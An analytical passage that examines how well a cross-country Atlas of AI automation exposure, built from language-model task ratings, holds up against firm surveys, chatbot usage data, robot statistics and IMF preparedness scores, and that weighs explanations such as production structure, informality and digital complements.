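Researchers could test the residuals directly by having a second model rate 1,000 tasks for each of the 124 countries, about 5% of the number of ratings in the Atlas. Sampling error would be about 1.5 points per country, small enough to check a residual of 8. They could also withhold the country's name and describe its wages, equipment and power supply instead. If China's residual then disappeared, the country's reputation would be the most likely explanation for it, unless the description had left out something important.

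Garg and colleagues also compared the Atlas's task ratings, averaged across countries and weighted by GDP, with earlier exposure scores. The ratings correlate at 0.54 with the scores Eloundou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4, and at 0.75 with human ratings, which were available for only 98 tasks. These correlations are reasonable support for the ranking of tasks, but the earlier scores can't be used to check the residuals because they don't differ by country.

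### Predicting which technologies firms use

Firm survey data provide a test that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. In the World Bank's Firm Adoption of Technology survey, firms report how they carry out common business functions, with answers ranging from manual work to advanced equipment and specialised software. Garg and colleagues used the survey to score how sophisticated the technology is in 2,808 combinations of country, industry and business function. The data cover 12 countries, from Burkina Faso and Ethiopia to Poland and South Korea.

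A test on 12 countries compared two models, one using the same exposure scores for an industry in every country and the other using scores that differed by country. Each model was fitted on 11 countries and used to predict the twelfth, with each country left out in turn. The country-specific scores gave better predictions in 11 of the 12 countries. The typical prediction error fell by 12.6%, from 13.1 to 11.4 points, and the share of variation explained rose from 35% to 50%.

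This shows that the Atlas contains real information about countries, but that information may be little more than how rich they are. The model with fixed scores could not distinguish Ethiopia from South Korea, so adding GDP per capita would also have improved its predictions. The comparison does not include a version with income. The test therefore supports the income gradient much more than the residual.

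After the team removed the averages for each country, industry and business function, the country-specific scores explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation in technology (an R-squared of 0.0008). The scores therefore did not show, for example, which industries in Ghana were unusually advanced by the standards of both Ghana and the industry. This would be expected if the model applied a general impression of Ghana to every industry. But errors in the survey would also weaken the relationship, and some industry groups may contain few firms.

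A second test used Eurostat data on the share of firms with at least ten employees that use any AI technology, in nine sectors and 23 European countries. The starting model already included the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. Adding the Atlas's AI-material scores reduced the typical error from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points and improved predictions for 19 of the 23 countries when they were left out of the fit. Because the index follows income closely, this is better evidence that the Atlas adds information beyond income. But the test covers only Europe, where countries differ much less than they do worldwide.

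Again, the Atlas's finer detail did not match firms' use of AI. With country and sector averages removed, the correlation between the two was −0.299, so where the Atlas rated a sector as unusually exposed for its country, firms there tended to use AI slightly less than expected. Garg and colleagues therefore treat the Eurostat results as support for broad differences between countries and between sectors, but not for the rating of a particular sector in a particular country.

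These failures don't directly refute the national residuals, because a residual is a country-level average and removing country averages removes it from the calculation. The Atlas could be right that China as a whole is more exposed than its income predicts and still be wrong about which Chinese industries are responsible. But the national average would be easier to trust if the model were also somewhat accurate about industries within a country.

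Data on the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, offer slightly more support for the Atlas's ratings of individual activities. For 95 countries in April and May 2026, Garg and colleagues compared each work activity's share of Claude use in a country with its share worldwide. If translation made up 2% of use worldwide and 3% in Kenya, for instance, the ratio for Kenya would be 1.5. They tested whether this ratio was higher in countries where the Atlas rated the activity as more exposed, after removing averages for each country and for each activity in each month.

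The correlation was only 0.02 for individual tasks but 0.19 for 34 broad categories of work, which means it explains about 0.04% of the variation across tasks and 4% across categories. It is probably stronger for categories because random errors in individual tasks average out. The correlation also became imprecise when the team gave more weight to activities with more use, so it is modest evidence that the model captures which kinds of work are easier to automate in which countries.

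### Use of ChatGPT and Claude after allowing for income

The Atlas comes closest to a test of the residual in a comparison with countries' overall use of ChatGPT and Claude. Garg and colleagues predicted both exposure and use from GDP per capita, internet use and world region, and then correlated what was left:

| Correlation with the exposed-task share | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Countries |
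|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT use that is for work | 0.20 | 0.40 | 105 |
| Share of Claude use that is for work | 0.34 | 0.47 | 95 |
| Overall ChatGPT use, ranked by use per person | 0.89 | 0.16 | 109 |
| Overall Claude use per person | 0.63 | −0.16 | 95 |

Countries that are more exposed than their income predicts also tend to devote a larger share of their AI use to work. The relationship is moderate, accounting for 16% of the remaining variation for ChatGPT and 22% for Claude. It is the best evidence that part of the residual is real, because the companies' usage data are independent of the Atlas's ratings and error alone would be unlikely to produce it.

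Overall ChatGPT use shows no such relationship. It is very closely linked to exposure, but almost entirely because both are related to income, internet access and region. With about 100 countries, the adjusted correlations of 0.16 and −0.16 are hard to distinguish from zero.

Garg and his co-authors argue that a measure of work tasks should produce this pattern, because overall use includes homework, recipes and conversation. That is fair, but the share of use that is for work can also mislead. A high share may only mean that few people outside offices have taken up the tool. Suppose 10% of adults in one country use ChatGPT and 60% of their messages are about work, while in another country 40% use it and 30% of their messages are about work. If users send equally many messages, the second country has half the work share but twice as much work use per adult.

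Overall use varies much more between countries than the work share does. So if the Atlas doesn't predict overall use after controlling for income, it probably doesn't predict work use per person very well either. Garg and his co-authors don't report a test of this, but multiplying the published measures of overall use and work share would allow a rough one for Claude.

The residuals could still be accurate despite their weak correlations with use, because chatbot data leave out ordinary software and machinery, and firms do not adopt every feasible use of AI. The adjustment for region also removes differences between regions, such as the large gap between lower-middle-income countries in the Middle East and those in sub-Saharan Africa, so the results in the table apply only to differences within a region.

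### Residuals that usage data cannot check

China and Iran are two of the most interesting cases, but they are also among the hardest to test. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in either country, so recorded use there can't show how much people would use them if they could. Microsoft's estimates of AI use suit China better because they include Chinese tools such as DeepSeek and ERNIE Bot, but the Atlas's validation does not use these estimates.

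The unusual pattern in the Middle East, where the upper-middle-income countries are less exposed than the lower-middle-income ones, depends entirely on the language model's ratings. The index by Murugan and colleagues, which uses only job mix, shows no comparable gap. Iran scores 0.254 and Iraq 0.243, while Egypt and Jordan, two of the region's lower-middle-income countries, score 0.254 and 0.255. If the Atlas is right, conditions for automation must be distinctly worse in Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Libya than in their slightly poorer neighbours. Sanctions and conflict make that plausible, but these countries are also best known for them, so the model's ratings may reflect reputation rather than actual conditions.

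Data on the poorest countries are also sparse. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* finds that exposure indices correlate with AI use across occupations, but it excludes low-income countries for lack of observations. It also finds that two occupational groups account for nearly three-quarters of AI use in middle-income countries, compared with more than half in high-income ones. National usage figures for middle-income countries may therefore mostly reflect a few kinds of worker and be a poor check on exposure in the rest of the economy.

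### Exposure from job mix and the use of AI

All the differences between countries in the index by Murugan and colleagues come from national labour statistics, so a false residual is more likely to come from a weak survey than from a country's reputation. Somalia, one of the poorest countries in the world, scores 0.259, higher than Viet Nam (0.225) and India (0.217). Trade may really employ an unusually large share of Somalis, or the survey may have missed many herders, who are hard to reach.

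Murugan and colleagues tested their index against usage data from three companies. Anthropic's figures measure Claude use per 100,000 working-age people in one week of February 2026. OpenAI publishes only a ranking of countries by ChatGPT use per person in 2025. Microsoft estimates the percentage of working-age people who used any of 19 generative AI tools in the first quarter of 2026. The table shows how much of the variation between countries each set of predictors explains.

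| Predictors | Claude (114 countries) | ChatGPT (88) | Microsoft (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 77% | 81% | 61% |
| Income | 84% | 87% | 60% |
| Income and exposure | 85% | 89% | 64% |
| Income and white-collar share | 86% | 91% | 67% |
| Income, white-collar share and exposure | 86% | 91% | 67% |

Exposure alone predicts the use of Claude and ChatGPT well, but income predicts it slightly better. Exposure adds almost nothing once income and the white-collar share of jobs are known, which is unsurprising because the index follows that share so closely. The little other information in the index, such as the difference between shop assistants and farmers, does not seem to help predict AI use.

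The relationship between exposure and Claude use depends heavily on which other differences between countries are controlled for. With no controls, a country that scores 0.10 higher on exposure has about 12 times as much Claude use per person. Among countries with equal incomes, it has a little over twice as much. Among countries that also have equal white-collar shares, there is practically no difference.

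In the rows that include income, exposure explains 10% to 14% of the variation in AI use that income leaves unexplained, depending on the company, and the white-collar share explains 16% to 27%. So countries with more office workers than their income predicts also tend to use more AI than their income predicts. The differences in job mix between countries with similar incomes therefore reflect more than noise in labour statistics, though they explain only a modest part of the differences in AI use.

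Exposure from job mix correlates with overall AI use at between 0.32 and 0.37 after adjusting for income. The Atlas's corresponding figures are 0.16 and −0.16. The two sets are not fully comparable, because Garg and colleagues also adjusted for internet use and region, and either adjustment could lower the correlation. Still, the evidence that residuals are related to how many people use AI is stronger for the simpler job-mix index, while the Atlas's residuals are related to the share of AI use that is for work.

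Income explains 60% of the variation in Microsoft's measure, compared with 84% and 87% for the other two. One possible reason is that Microsoft counts many tools, including some from China and Russia, whereas use of a single American product also depends on where its maker sells it and what it costs. A country can therefore look like an unusually light user of AI in one company's data and an average one in another's. Because the residual in use is uncertain, it provides only a limited test of the residual in exposure.

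### Employment in firms that adopt AI

If the residuals matter for workers, they should eventually show up in employment as well as in chatbot use. In the broadest study so far, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) analyse 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They infer that a company has adopted AI when it advertises work that involves generative AI, and then compare its foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies.

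When companies adopt AI, the share of junior staff in their affiliates falls, mainly because the affiliates employ more senior people rather than fewer junior ones. Total employment may even grow slightly. Senior employment also shifts towards occupations more exposed to AI. Junior employment appears to shift away from them, though the estimates are less certain. Higher exposure can therefore accompany rising demand for some workers and falling demand for others within the same company.

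These headline results combine the 41 countries, so they do not show whether AI has different effects in richer and poorer ones, or in countries that are more exposed than their income predicts. The Atlas's ratings are also meant to describe ordinary firms, whereas foreign affiliates can often use their parent company's systems and expertise. An affiliate in Nairobi may therefore be able to automate tasks that an ordinary Kenyan firm cannot.

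## Production structure as an explanation

If ordinary workplaces in China are easier to automate than those in other countries with similar incomes, its factories are an obvious possible reason. Production structure means a country's industries, its capital per worker, the size of its firms, and how many of them are formal (registered and taxed). The hypothesis is that, among countries with equal incomes, those with more manufacturing, more capital per worker and larger formal firms have more tasks worth automating.

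This is separate from the job-mix effect, because the exposed-task share that Garg and colleagues compute does not depend on how many people work in each job or industry. Production structure can raise the share only by making automation more feasible in typical workplaces.

### Why firm size and capital could matter

Suppose a packing machine costs $100,000 and lasts ten years, so it loses $10,000 of its value each year. Interest at 10% adds $10,000 a year and maintenance $4,000. An employer saves money by buying it if

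**m × w > C**

*m* is the number of packers the machine would replace in that workplace, *w* is the annual cost of a packer, and *C* is the annual cost of the machine, $24,000. If a packer costs $6,000 a year, the machine saves money only if it replaces more than four, so it would save money in a plant with ten packers but not in a bakery with three.

Two countries with the same wages can therefore differ in exposure. If small bakeries do most of the packing in one country and large plants do most of it in the other, the task is exposed only in the second, because the Atlas defines exposure by what typical employers would do. The cost of credit also matters. If small firms pay 20% interest, the machine costs them $34,000 a year and has to replace nearly six packers to break even.

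Production structure is hard to separate from income because the same formula includes wages. If packers earn $1,000 a year, the machine has to replace more than 24 of them to save money, and few plants have that many, while at $30,000 it only has to replace one. The size of the typical plant determines whether the machine saves money only at wages in between, which would fit the Atlas's finding that exposure varies most among middle-income countries. Exposure may also vary less among low-income countries simply because so few of their tasks are exposed.

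Manufacturing, capital and firm size do not always go together. Bangladesh has large garment factories with little automated equipment, because labour there is cheap. The Gulf oil exporters have a lot of capital per worker, but much of it is in oil facilities and buildings. Evidence that machinery matters therefore doesn't show that a large manufacturing sector does.

### Exposure by industry

Garg and colleagues also sort their tasks into 88 industries. The table gives the percentage of tasks exposed in some of them. The last three rows are averages of the published figures, with each industry counted equally.

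| Industry | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food products | 18 | 47 | 74 | 87 |
| Beverages | 27 | 54 | 82 | 94 |
| Clothing | 10 | 37 | 60 | 71 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 11 | 24 | 42 | 53 |
| Financial services | 35 | 58 | 67 | 75 |
| Health | 10 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Manufacturing (22 industries) | 15 | 39 | 62 | 73 |
| Information and finance (9 industries) | 35 | 58 | 71 | 78 |
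| Education, health and care (4 industries) | 8 | 20 | 27 | 32 |

From low-income to high-income countries, exposure rises by 58 points in manufacturing, 43 in information and finance, and 24 in education, health and care. Exposure in manufacturing is 20 points lower than in information and finance in low-income countries, but only 5 points lower in high-income ones. National conditions seem to affect exposure more in manufacturing than in the other two sectors.

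In relative terms, the contrast between factories and hospitals disappears. Exposure in health is 3.9 times as high in rich countries as in poor ones, and exposure in beverages is 3.5 times as high. Points are the better measure here because a country's total exposure depends on how many tasks cross the threshold. But the small rise in health may reflect the nature of the work more than how hospitals operate, since no current technology can dress a wound in any country.

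The kind of technology that work is exposed to also changes with income. In chemicals, most of the exposed work in lower-middle-income countries is exposed to rule-based software, while machinery is the main source of exposure in upper-middle-income and high-income countries. This is consistent with plants becoming more mechanised as countries grow richer.

These figures do not directly test whether exposure depends on how an industry produces. Garg and colleagues link each industry to the same tasks in every country, so a brewery in Burundi has the same task list as one in Belgium. Only the language model's assessment of whether those tasks could be automated there changes. The figures also do not separate production structure from income, because wages rise from tier to tier along with everything else.

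Comparing rankings offers some support for the hypothesis. Ratings for a generic workplace and ratings for a named country order industries somewhat differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation for occupations is 0.92, so national conditions change the order of industries more. Part of this difference could be noise, because the industry comparison covers only 24 divisions and the rating for each detailed industry is based on about 29 tasks.

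The hypothesis also predicts that countries with similar incomes will differ most in the industries they organise most differently. The World Bank's firm survey showed no evidence of this, since the Atlas's scores did not identify the industries in which a country's technology was unusually advanced.

### Machinery and robots

Robot data provide a check on the machinery ratings that does not rely on a language model. Garg and colleagues compare the share of manufacturing tasks that machinery could take over with two measures of robot use:

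| Measure of robot use | Countries | Correlation with exposure to machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Share of manufacturers using industrial robots, 2022 | 23 | 0.69 |
| Robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 (logarithm) | 19 | 0.48 |

Both correlations are positive, but the one for robot density is imprecise. With 19 countries, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.77. Robot density may also be the weaker match for the Atlas ratings because a few highly automated car plants can raise it a great deal, while the ratings cover ordinary workplaces.

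Neither correlation is adjusted for income, which could account for much of the relationship. Suppose that, in these countries, GDP per capita has a correlation of 0.8 with exposure to machinery and 0.6 with robot use. Income alone would then produce a correlation of 0.48 between exposure and robot use (0.8 times 0.6), as high as the observed correlation for robot density. For the share of manufacturers using robots, a correlation of 0.44 would remain after adjusting for income. The 0.8 and 0.6 are only illustrative, but anyone with the published data could calculate the real values.

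Machinery can also explain only part of the difference between rich and poor countries, roughly 13 of the 41 points in total exposure. If production structure explains more than a third of the difference, it must also make work easier to automate with software. This could happen, for instance, because large firms have standard procedures and enough transactions to justify buying a system.

### China, oil exporters and service economies

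China differs from most countries at its income level in how much it manufactures. It produces over 30% of the world's manufacturing output, according to a column in the Gulf Times. Its share of world GDP is about 17%, so manufacturing's share of China's economy is roughly 1.8 times its share of the world economy. The same column reports that China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and now has just over 2 million, almost half of the world's total.

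These totals fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence about a typical Chinese plant. China has more than 100 million factory workers, so 2 million robots come to fewer than 20 per thousand workers. Many of the robots are in car and electronics factories, which are more advanced than the ordinary workplaces the Atlas rates.

To test whether machinery explains China's residual of about 8 points, we can compare the share of tasks that machinery could automate in China with the share normal for its income. In high-income countries, the share averages 14%. If 12% is normal at China's income, China's share would have to be about 20% for machinery to explain the whole residual. If it is close to 12%, the extra exposure must come from software and AI, and factories would be a less convincing explanation. Garg and colleagues have released the ratings needed for this comparison.

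Oil exporters should be less exposed to AI automation than their income predicts, because oil revenue raises GDP per capita without putting machines into ordinary workshops. That would help explain why Algeria, Iran, Iraq and Libya are less exposed on average than their slightly poorer neighbours.

The region's high-income countries, most of them oil exporters, complicate this account because they are as exposed as high-income Europe. Perhaps rich oil exporters can afford to equip their offices, ports and hospitals even if they have few factories, in which case capital matters more than manufacturing. Iran does not fit easily either, because it has one of the region's largest car industries but belongs to the group with low average exposure. The average does not show whether Iran itself is an exception.

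High-income countries differ greatly in what they produce. Luxembourg relies largely on finance, Germany has a large manufacturing sector, and Kuwait exports oil. But the regional averages of exposure for high-income countries all lie between 56% and 58%. Among rich countries, what a country produces seems to matter little for exposure, at least across regional averages. As in the packing example, the reason may be that high wages make automation worthwhile even for small firms.

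### Premature deindustrialisation

Countries can reach the same income by different routes. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), the economist Dani Rodrik found that manufacturing's share of employment now peaks at a lower level, and at a lower income, than it did in the countries that industrialised early. Many developing countries moved into services before they had built much industry. This pattern was strong in Latin America, but East Asian countries that export manufactured goods largely escaped it.

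In Rodrik's explanation, countries without an advantage in manufacturing open up to trade, import cheap factory goods, and lose part of their own industry. Technical progress in richer countries also helps lower the relative price of manufactured goods, which puts further pressure on these countries' producers. A country can still grow through mining, farming or services, but it will have fewer large plants, maintenance firms and experienced machine operators than one that reached the same income through industry.

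If this history matters for exposure, upper-middle-income countries should be more exposed in East Asia than in Latin America. They are, with averages of 53% and 47%. But without China, the gap shrinks to about 3 points, which differences in income within the tier could easily produce.

In the lower-middle tier, both regions average 32%, so East Asia has no apparent advantage. This is a rough test, because the tier in East Asia and the Pacific includes both Viet Nam, a major exporter of manufactures, and Papua New Guinea, which has few factories. Manufacturing shares for individual countries would allow a much better test. Even so, if a history of industrialisation had a large effect on exposure, some of that effect should be visible in the regional averages.

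### Informal work

Informal workers lack the legal and social protection of formal employment. They typically work for themselves or in small businesses such as market stalls and repair shops. Garg and colleagues find that work is less exposed to AI automation in countries with more informal employment. One reason, as in the packing example, is that a small business rarely has enough of any one task to justify buying a machine. It may also have no payroll to automate.

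The Atlas's explanations of its ratings also mention scale. In 2,000 pairs, each covering one task in two countries, the explanation for the unexposed rating was more likely to refer to fragmented archives, manual handling, or small-scale manual work without the infrastructure or scale for automation. This shows that the language model treats small firms as an obstacle to automation, but it is not independent evidence that they are one.

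Data on AI use suggest a similar divide between a small modern sector and the rest of the economy. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) calculates an index of how concentrated the value of AI use is within each country. The index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries and is close to 1.0 in developing economies, where a small group of professionals generates nearly all the value. Because the data cover only use, they don't show how much work outside this group could be automated.

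The link between informality and replacement is harder to interpret because it reverses after adjusting for income. Across 92 countries, higher informality goes with a larger replace-only share of exposed tasks. But when Garg and colleagues adjust for the logarithm of GDP per capita, more informal countries have a smaller replace-only share than less informal countries with the same income.

The unadjusted relationship arises because the poorest countries have the most informal work, and much of the little exposed work they have is simple clerical tasks that software could take over completely.

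Garg and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reversal. The first is that formal employment makes labour more expensive, which gives employers a stronger reason to replace it. They cite a 2018 study of Brazil by Gabriel Ulyssea, in which tougher action against off-the-books hiring made workers more expensive, most of all for formal firms with low productivity. In the packing example, *w* rises and the machine pays for itself sooner. The second explanation is that formal firms have better financing, records and organisation, which make automation possible. Managers then decide whether to use it to replace workers or assist them.

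The reversal could also come from adjusting for income with a straight line. In this simplified example, all countries in a tier are identical. The replace-only shares are the Atlas's tier averages, and the incomes and informality rates are realistic round numbers.

| Income tier | Income per head | Informal workers, % | Replace-only, % of exposed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $650 | 90 | 45 |
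| Lower-middle | $2,300 | 80 | 36 |
| Upper-middle | $8,000 | 50 | 36 |
| High | $35,000 | 15 | 37 |

If each tier has as many countries as it does in the Atlas, a 10-point increase in informality is associated with a replace-only share about 0.4 points higher. Adjusting linearly for the logarithm of income makes the relationship negative, even though informality has no effect within any tier.

The sign changes because neither column falls in a straight line as income rises. The replace-only share falls sharply between the two poorest tiers and then levels off, so a straight line underestimates it for low-income countries and overestimates it for lower-middle-income ones. Informality falls slowly at first and then faster, so a straight line errs in the opposite direction for both groups. Lower-middle-income countries therefore seem to have unusually high informality and unusually little replace-only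 work for their income.

The true relationship within tiers may still be negative, as the explanations based on labour costs and organisation predict. Comparing countries within the same tier, or fitting a curve for income, would help settle this. Until then, the reversal is weak evidence that formal employment leads firms to replace workers.

### Whether growth from AI will reach poor countries

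If a country needs machinery and large firms before much of its work can be automated, its production structure could also limit how much it gains from AI. Economists are only beginning to study this. In *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*, Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) examine whether growth driven by AI will spread to poorer countries.

In the essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren distinguishes AI that makes information abundant from AI that makes some forms of intelligence abundant. Many poorer countries are preparing for the first kind, with small models that give advice on health, farming or business over mobile phones, while rich economies are preparing for the second. Björkegren asks whether advanced AI will let poorer countries skip human knowledge work or leave them behind.

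The distinction between advising workers and automating their work matters for production structure because advice by phone can reach a farmer or shopkeeper who has no machinery or employees. Automating the work usually requires more than a phone. Automating a harvest, for example, requires machinery, however accurate the crop forecast is.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has published an argument that AI-driven growth will favour rich countries at first, because their GDP depends more on cognitive tasks, which AI will probably automate before physical ones. This is close to the job-mix explanation of exposure, but it is based on the value of the work rather than the number of people doing it.

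Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, looks further ahead, to a world in which robots doing economically valuable work drive growth. Poor countries would find it harder to export, capital would tend to flow to rich ones, and growing through exports from labour-intensive factories would probably stop working. Proenca therefore recommends that poor countries help their firms acquire AI-enhanced machines, and looks for obstacles to this in firms' own decisions to invest in technology.

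If Proenca is right, fewer countries will be able to industrialise as China did, and differences in production structure between countries with similar incomes could last. But Proenca takes transformative AI as given and does not predict whether or when it will arrive. The argument is also about growth, not exposure, and a country with high exposure can still grow slowly if its firms don't invest.

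### The missing causal evidence

No study has yet isolated the effect of production structure on exposure, because all the evidence comes from comparisons between countries, which also differ in schooling, government and internet access. Garg and colleagues predict exposure from nine national characteristics, which include capital per worker but not manufacturing's share of the economy, firm size or informality, so their weak results within income tiers are not evidence against the hypothesis. Their capital variable also measures machinery poorly, because it covers the whole capital stock, including buildings, and dates from 2019.

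Income may also shape production structure. The theoretical paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* assumes that an advanced and a developing country differ only in total factor productivity, the output they get from given amounts of labour and capital. In the model, higher productivity raises wages, which makes robots more worthwhile, so the advanced country benefits more when robots improve. Differences in robot use in such a model result from differences in productivity, and production structure would have no separate effect among countries with equal productivity.

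Changes in trade policy could provide a better test. Garg and colleagues suggest studying how changes in tariffs on imported machinery affect investment and physical automation. If one country cut its tariffs and a similar country did not, a larger rise in automation in the first would be evidence that access to machinery matters. The comparison would be less convincing if the government had cut tariffs because firms were already planning to automate.

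A cheaper experiment could show whether the Atlas's ratings take production structure into account. Researchers could ask the language model to rate the same bottling task in the same country for a plant with five workers and one with 500. They could then keep the plant the same and change the country's name. If the name changed the rating much more than the plant's size did, the residuals would be poor evidence about production structure.

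## Connectivity, skills and institutions as explanations

Even a large, modern plant gains little from invoicing software unless its suppliers send digital bills, its internet connection is reliable, someone on the staff can run the system, and the tax office accepts electronic records. Economists call these complements because each makes the others more valuable. The hypothesis is that countries with equal incomes differ in how many of these complements they have, and that work is easier to automate where there are more of them.

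This explanation overlaps with the one based on production structure, since large formal firms keep better records, but the two can lead to opposite predictions. For example, a country with small firms but cheap broadband, good schools and an efficient tax office should be more exposed than its income predicts if complements matter most, and less exposed if firm size matters most.

Small shortfalls in several complements can combine into a large one. If a task needs four complements and 80% of workplaces have each one, independently of the others, then 41% of workplaces have all four. If only 60% have each, 13% have all four. The real difference would be smaller, because complements tend to occur together. For example, an office with no internet connection rarely has digital records.

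Countries with similar incomes differ in how ready they seem to adopt AI. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* rates this readiness from 0 to 1. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* gives scores of 0.49 for India and 0.38 for Bangladesh, although the two countries have about the same GDP per capita. That gap is almost as large as the one between India and China, which scores 0.63 and is about five times as rich as India.

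Evidence from firms also suggests that complements matter. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms with more exposed jobs hire more people with generative AI skills, and that exposure leads to adoption more often in firms that already had more technical skills, managerial capacity and more complex jobs in 2022. The study treats exposure as a feature of the jobs, and its finding is about adoption, whereas in the Atlas a missing complement can make the task itself unexposed.

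### Nine characteristics of 68 countries

Garg and colleagues looked for the national characteristics that best predict exposure. The candidates were GDP per capita, internet use, investment, capital per worker, years of schooling, a human capital index, trade in goods, government effectiveness, and regulatory quality.

The method, a random forest, consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts countries with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 60% of people use the internet and then whether GDP per capita is above $8,000. It predicts a country's exposure by averaging the exposure of the countries with the same answers. A single tree tends to fit its data too closely, so the method builds each tree from a different random sample of countries and averages the trees' predictions.

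The team then divided each prediction among the nine characteristics. If the average prediction is 40% and the forest predicts 52% for one country, the 12 extra points might be 5 for GDP per capita, 4 for internet use and 3 for the other seven characteristics combined. The method is the same Shapley calculation that divided the gap between the hypothetical countries of clerks and farmers, here averaged over the orders in which the nine characteristics can be added. A characteristic's overall contribution is the average size of its effect across countries, ignoring sign. Because forests involve chance, the team grew five and averaged the results.

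GDP per capita and internet use contribute most to predictions of the share of tasks that are exposed, and exposure rises with both. Schooling, government effectiveness, regulatory quality and human capital come next. Capital per worker contributes less to these predictions, but it is the most important predictor of the share of exposed tasks in which technology would only assist workers. That result holds when any one country is left out. It may be less robust to the choice of language model, since two models gave the same answer less than half the time on whether technology would replace workers, assist them or do both.

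Countries with more effective governments have more exposed work, but a smaller share of it is replace-only. Garg and colleagues suggest that the conditions that make automation possible do not necessarily lead employers to replace workers. A simpler possibility is that the pattern in replace-only shares mostly reflects a difference between the poorest countries and the rest, since only the low-income tier has a clearly higher share.

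### Why the ranking is fragile

The two governance measures have a correlation of 0.96. The other eight characteristics together account for about 95% of the variation in either one. When two predictors are nearly identical, some trees in the forest use one and some use the other, so their importance is split between them. Governance as a whole might therefore contribute more than internet use, even though each measure ranks below it. Education has the same problem, because the human capital index is based partly on years of schooling. Garg and colleagues advise readers to interpret related characteristics as groups.

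Old data can also lower a characteristic's rank. The schooling data are from 2015, the data on human capital and capital per worker are from 2019, and the GDP and governance data are from 2024. If a country has expanded its schools since 2015, the random forest may attribute the resulting exposure to GDP rather than to schooling.

The 56 countries excluded for lack of data are probably not typical, because statistics tend to be worst in poor countries and those at war. Removing investment, human capital and capital per worker from the analysis raises the number of countries from 68 to 90, and GDP, internet use, governance and schooling remain the leading group. This makes it less likely that the result depends on which countries are included, but it does not test capital per worker any further.

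A bigger limitation is that the forests pool rich and poor countries. Internet use would rank high even if it only separated rich countries like Denmark from poor ones like Chad. Within income tiers, the nine characteristics explain less of the variation, and their ranking may be quite different.

In separate evidence from the worker surveys, Lewandowski and colleagues find that exposure rises most steeply with computer use in sectors where more than 60% of workers already have a computer. By their coefficients, a 17-point increase in computer use from 58% of workers goes with more than twice the rise in exposure that accompanies the same increase from 20%. One would expect this of complements, since emailed invoices are of little use until most suppliers have email. But the surveys' exposure scores are partly based on questions about email and spreadsheets, so some of the relationship follows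 from how exposure is measured.

They also find that exposure is higher where more firms have a website, but is unrelated to the share of firms that license foreign technology. Websites and computer use are only loosely correlated (0.37 across countries and sectors), so a single measure of connectivity can leave out much of firms' use of digital technology.

### Preparedness after allowing for income

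The comparison with the IMF's index comes closer to the question of why countries with similar incomes differ, because Garg and colleagues removed the effect of GDP per capita from both sides. The index is the average of four parts:

| Part of the index | Examples of what it measures | Correlation with AI-material share | After removing GDP per capita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Internet users, broadband, mobile payments, online public services | 0.91 | 0.50 |
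| Human capital and labour market policies | Schooling, digital skills, retraining, social protection | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Regulation and ethics | Legal adaptability, government effectiveness | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending, patents, credit, tariffs | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Whole index | All of the above | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Countries that are better prepared than their income predicts also tend to have a higher AI-material share than it predicts. This relationship is closest for digital infrastructure and almost absent for innovation and economic integration. With about 120 countries, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.35 to 0.62 for digital infrastructure, 0.21 to 0.52 for human capital and 0.15 to 0.47 for regulation. These intervals overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain.

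All these figures concern the AI-material share. For total exposure, Garg and colleagues report only an unadjusted correlation of 0.88 with the whole index. The results could therefore help explain why AI matters more to automation in one country than in another with the same income, but not why one has more exposed work overall.

Even for AI, the adjusted correlations may reflect general development. GDP per capita measures development imperfectly, so adjusting for it leaves some differences in development. Suppose development has a correlation of 0.95 with both GDP per capita and the AI-material share, and preparedness is related to the AI-material share only because both follow development. Given the unadjusted correlations in the table, adjusting for GDP per capita would leave correlations of 0.51 for digital infrastructure, 0.38 for human capital, 0.34 for regulation and 0.26 for innovation.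 The first three almost exactly match those Garg and colleagues found.

This example shows that a correlation of 0.50 is not evidence that digital infrastructure matters more than development in general. The hypothesis could still be true, because good networks, schools and government are a large part of what development means. The result for innovation, 0.07, is more informative because it is well below the 0.26 in the example. Such a low figure makes sense if exposure depends on what ordinary firms can do with products already on the market, since those firms need connectivity and skills more than patents.

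The comparison also isn't independent of the forests, because the index and the forests share internet use, schooling and government effectiveness as inputs. Their agreement therefore comes partly from using the same data. Several of the index's other inputs are opinions, such as those about how well the law adapts to digital business, so the IMF recommends using the index to find areas for improvement rather than to rank countries. Opinions could also create a false match with the Atlas if the experts' answers and the language model's both reflected the same national reputations. Digital infrastructure is less vulnerable to this because most of its inputs are counts, such as the numbers of subscribers and servers.

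### Well-prepared countries with simple economies

The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* identifies 24 countries whose IMF preparedness scores are well above what their economic complexity predicts. The index of economic complexity measures how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. The 24 countries include Rwanda, Ghana, India, Viet Nam, Morocco, Tunisia and China, so a country can have many complements to AI without an advanced production structure.

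The list fits some of the Atlas's residuals. It includes China, which is more exposed than its income predicts, and Morocco and Tunisia, which are lower-middle-income countries in the Middle East and North Africa, where exposure in that tier is unusually high. It omits Algeria, Iran, Iraq and Libya, whose average exposure is unusually low, although missing data could also keep a country off the list. A few matches among 24 countries are weak evidence, and the list adjusts for complexity but not for income. A proper test would compare preparedness with exposure across all countries after adjusting for both.

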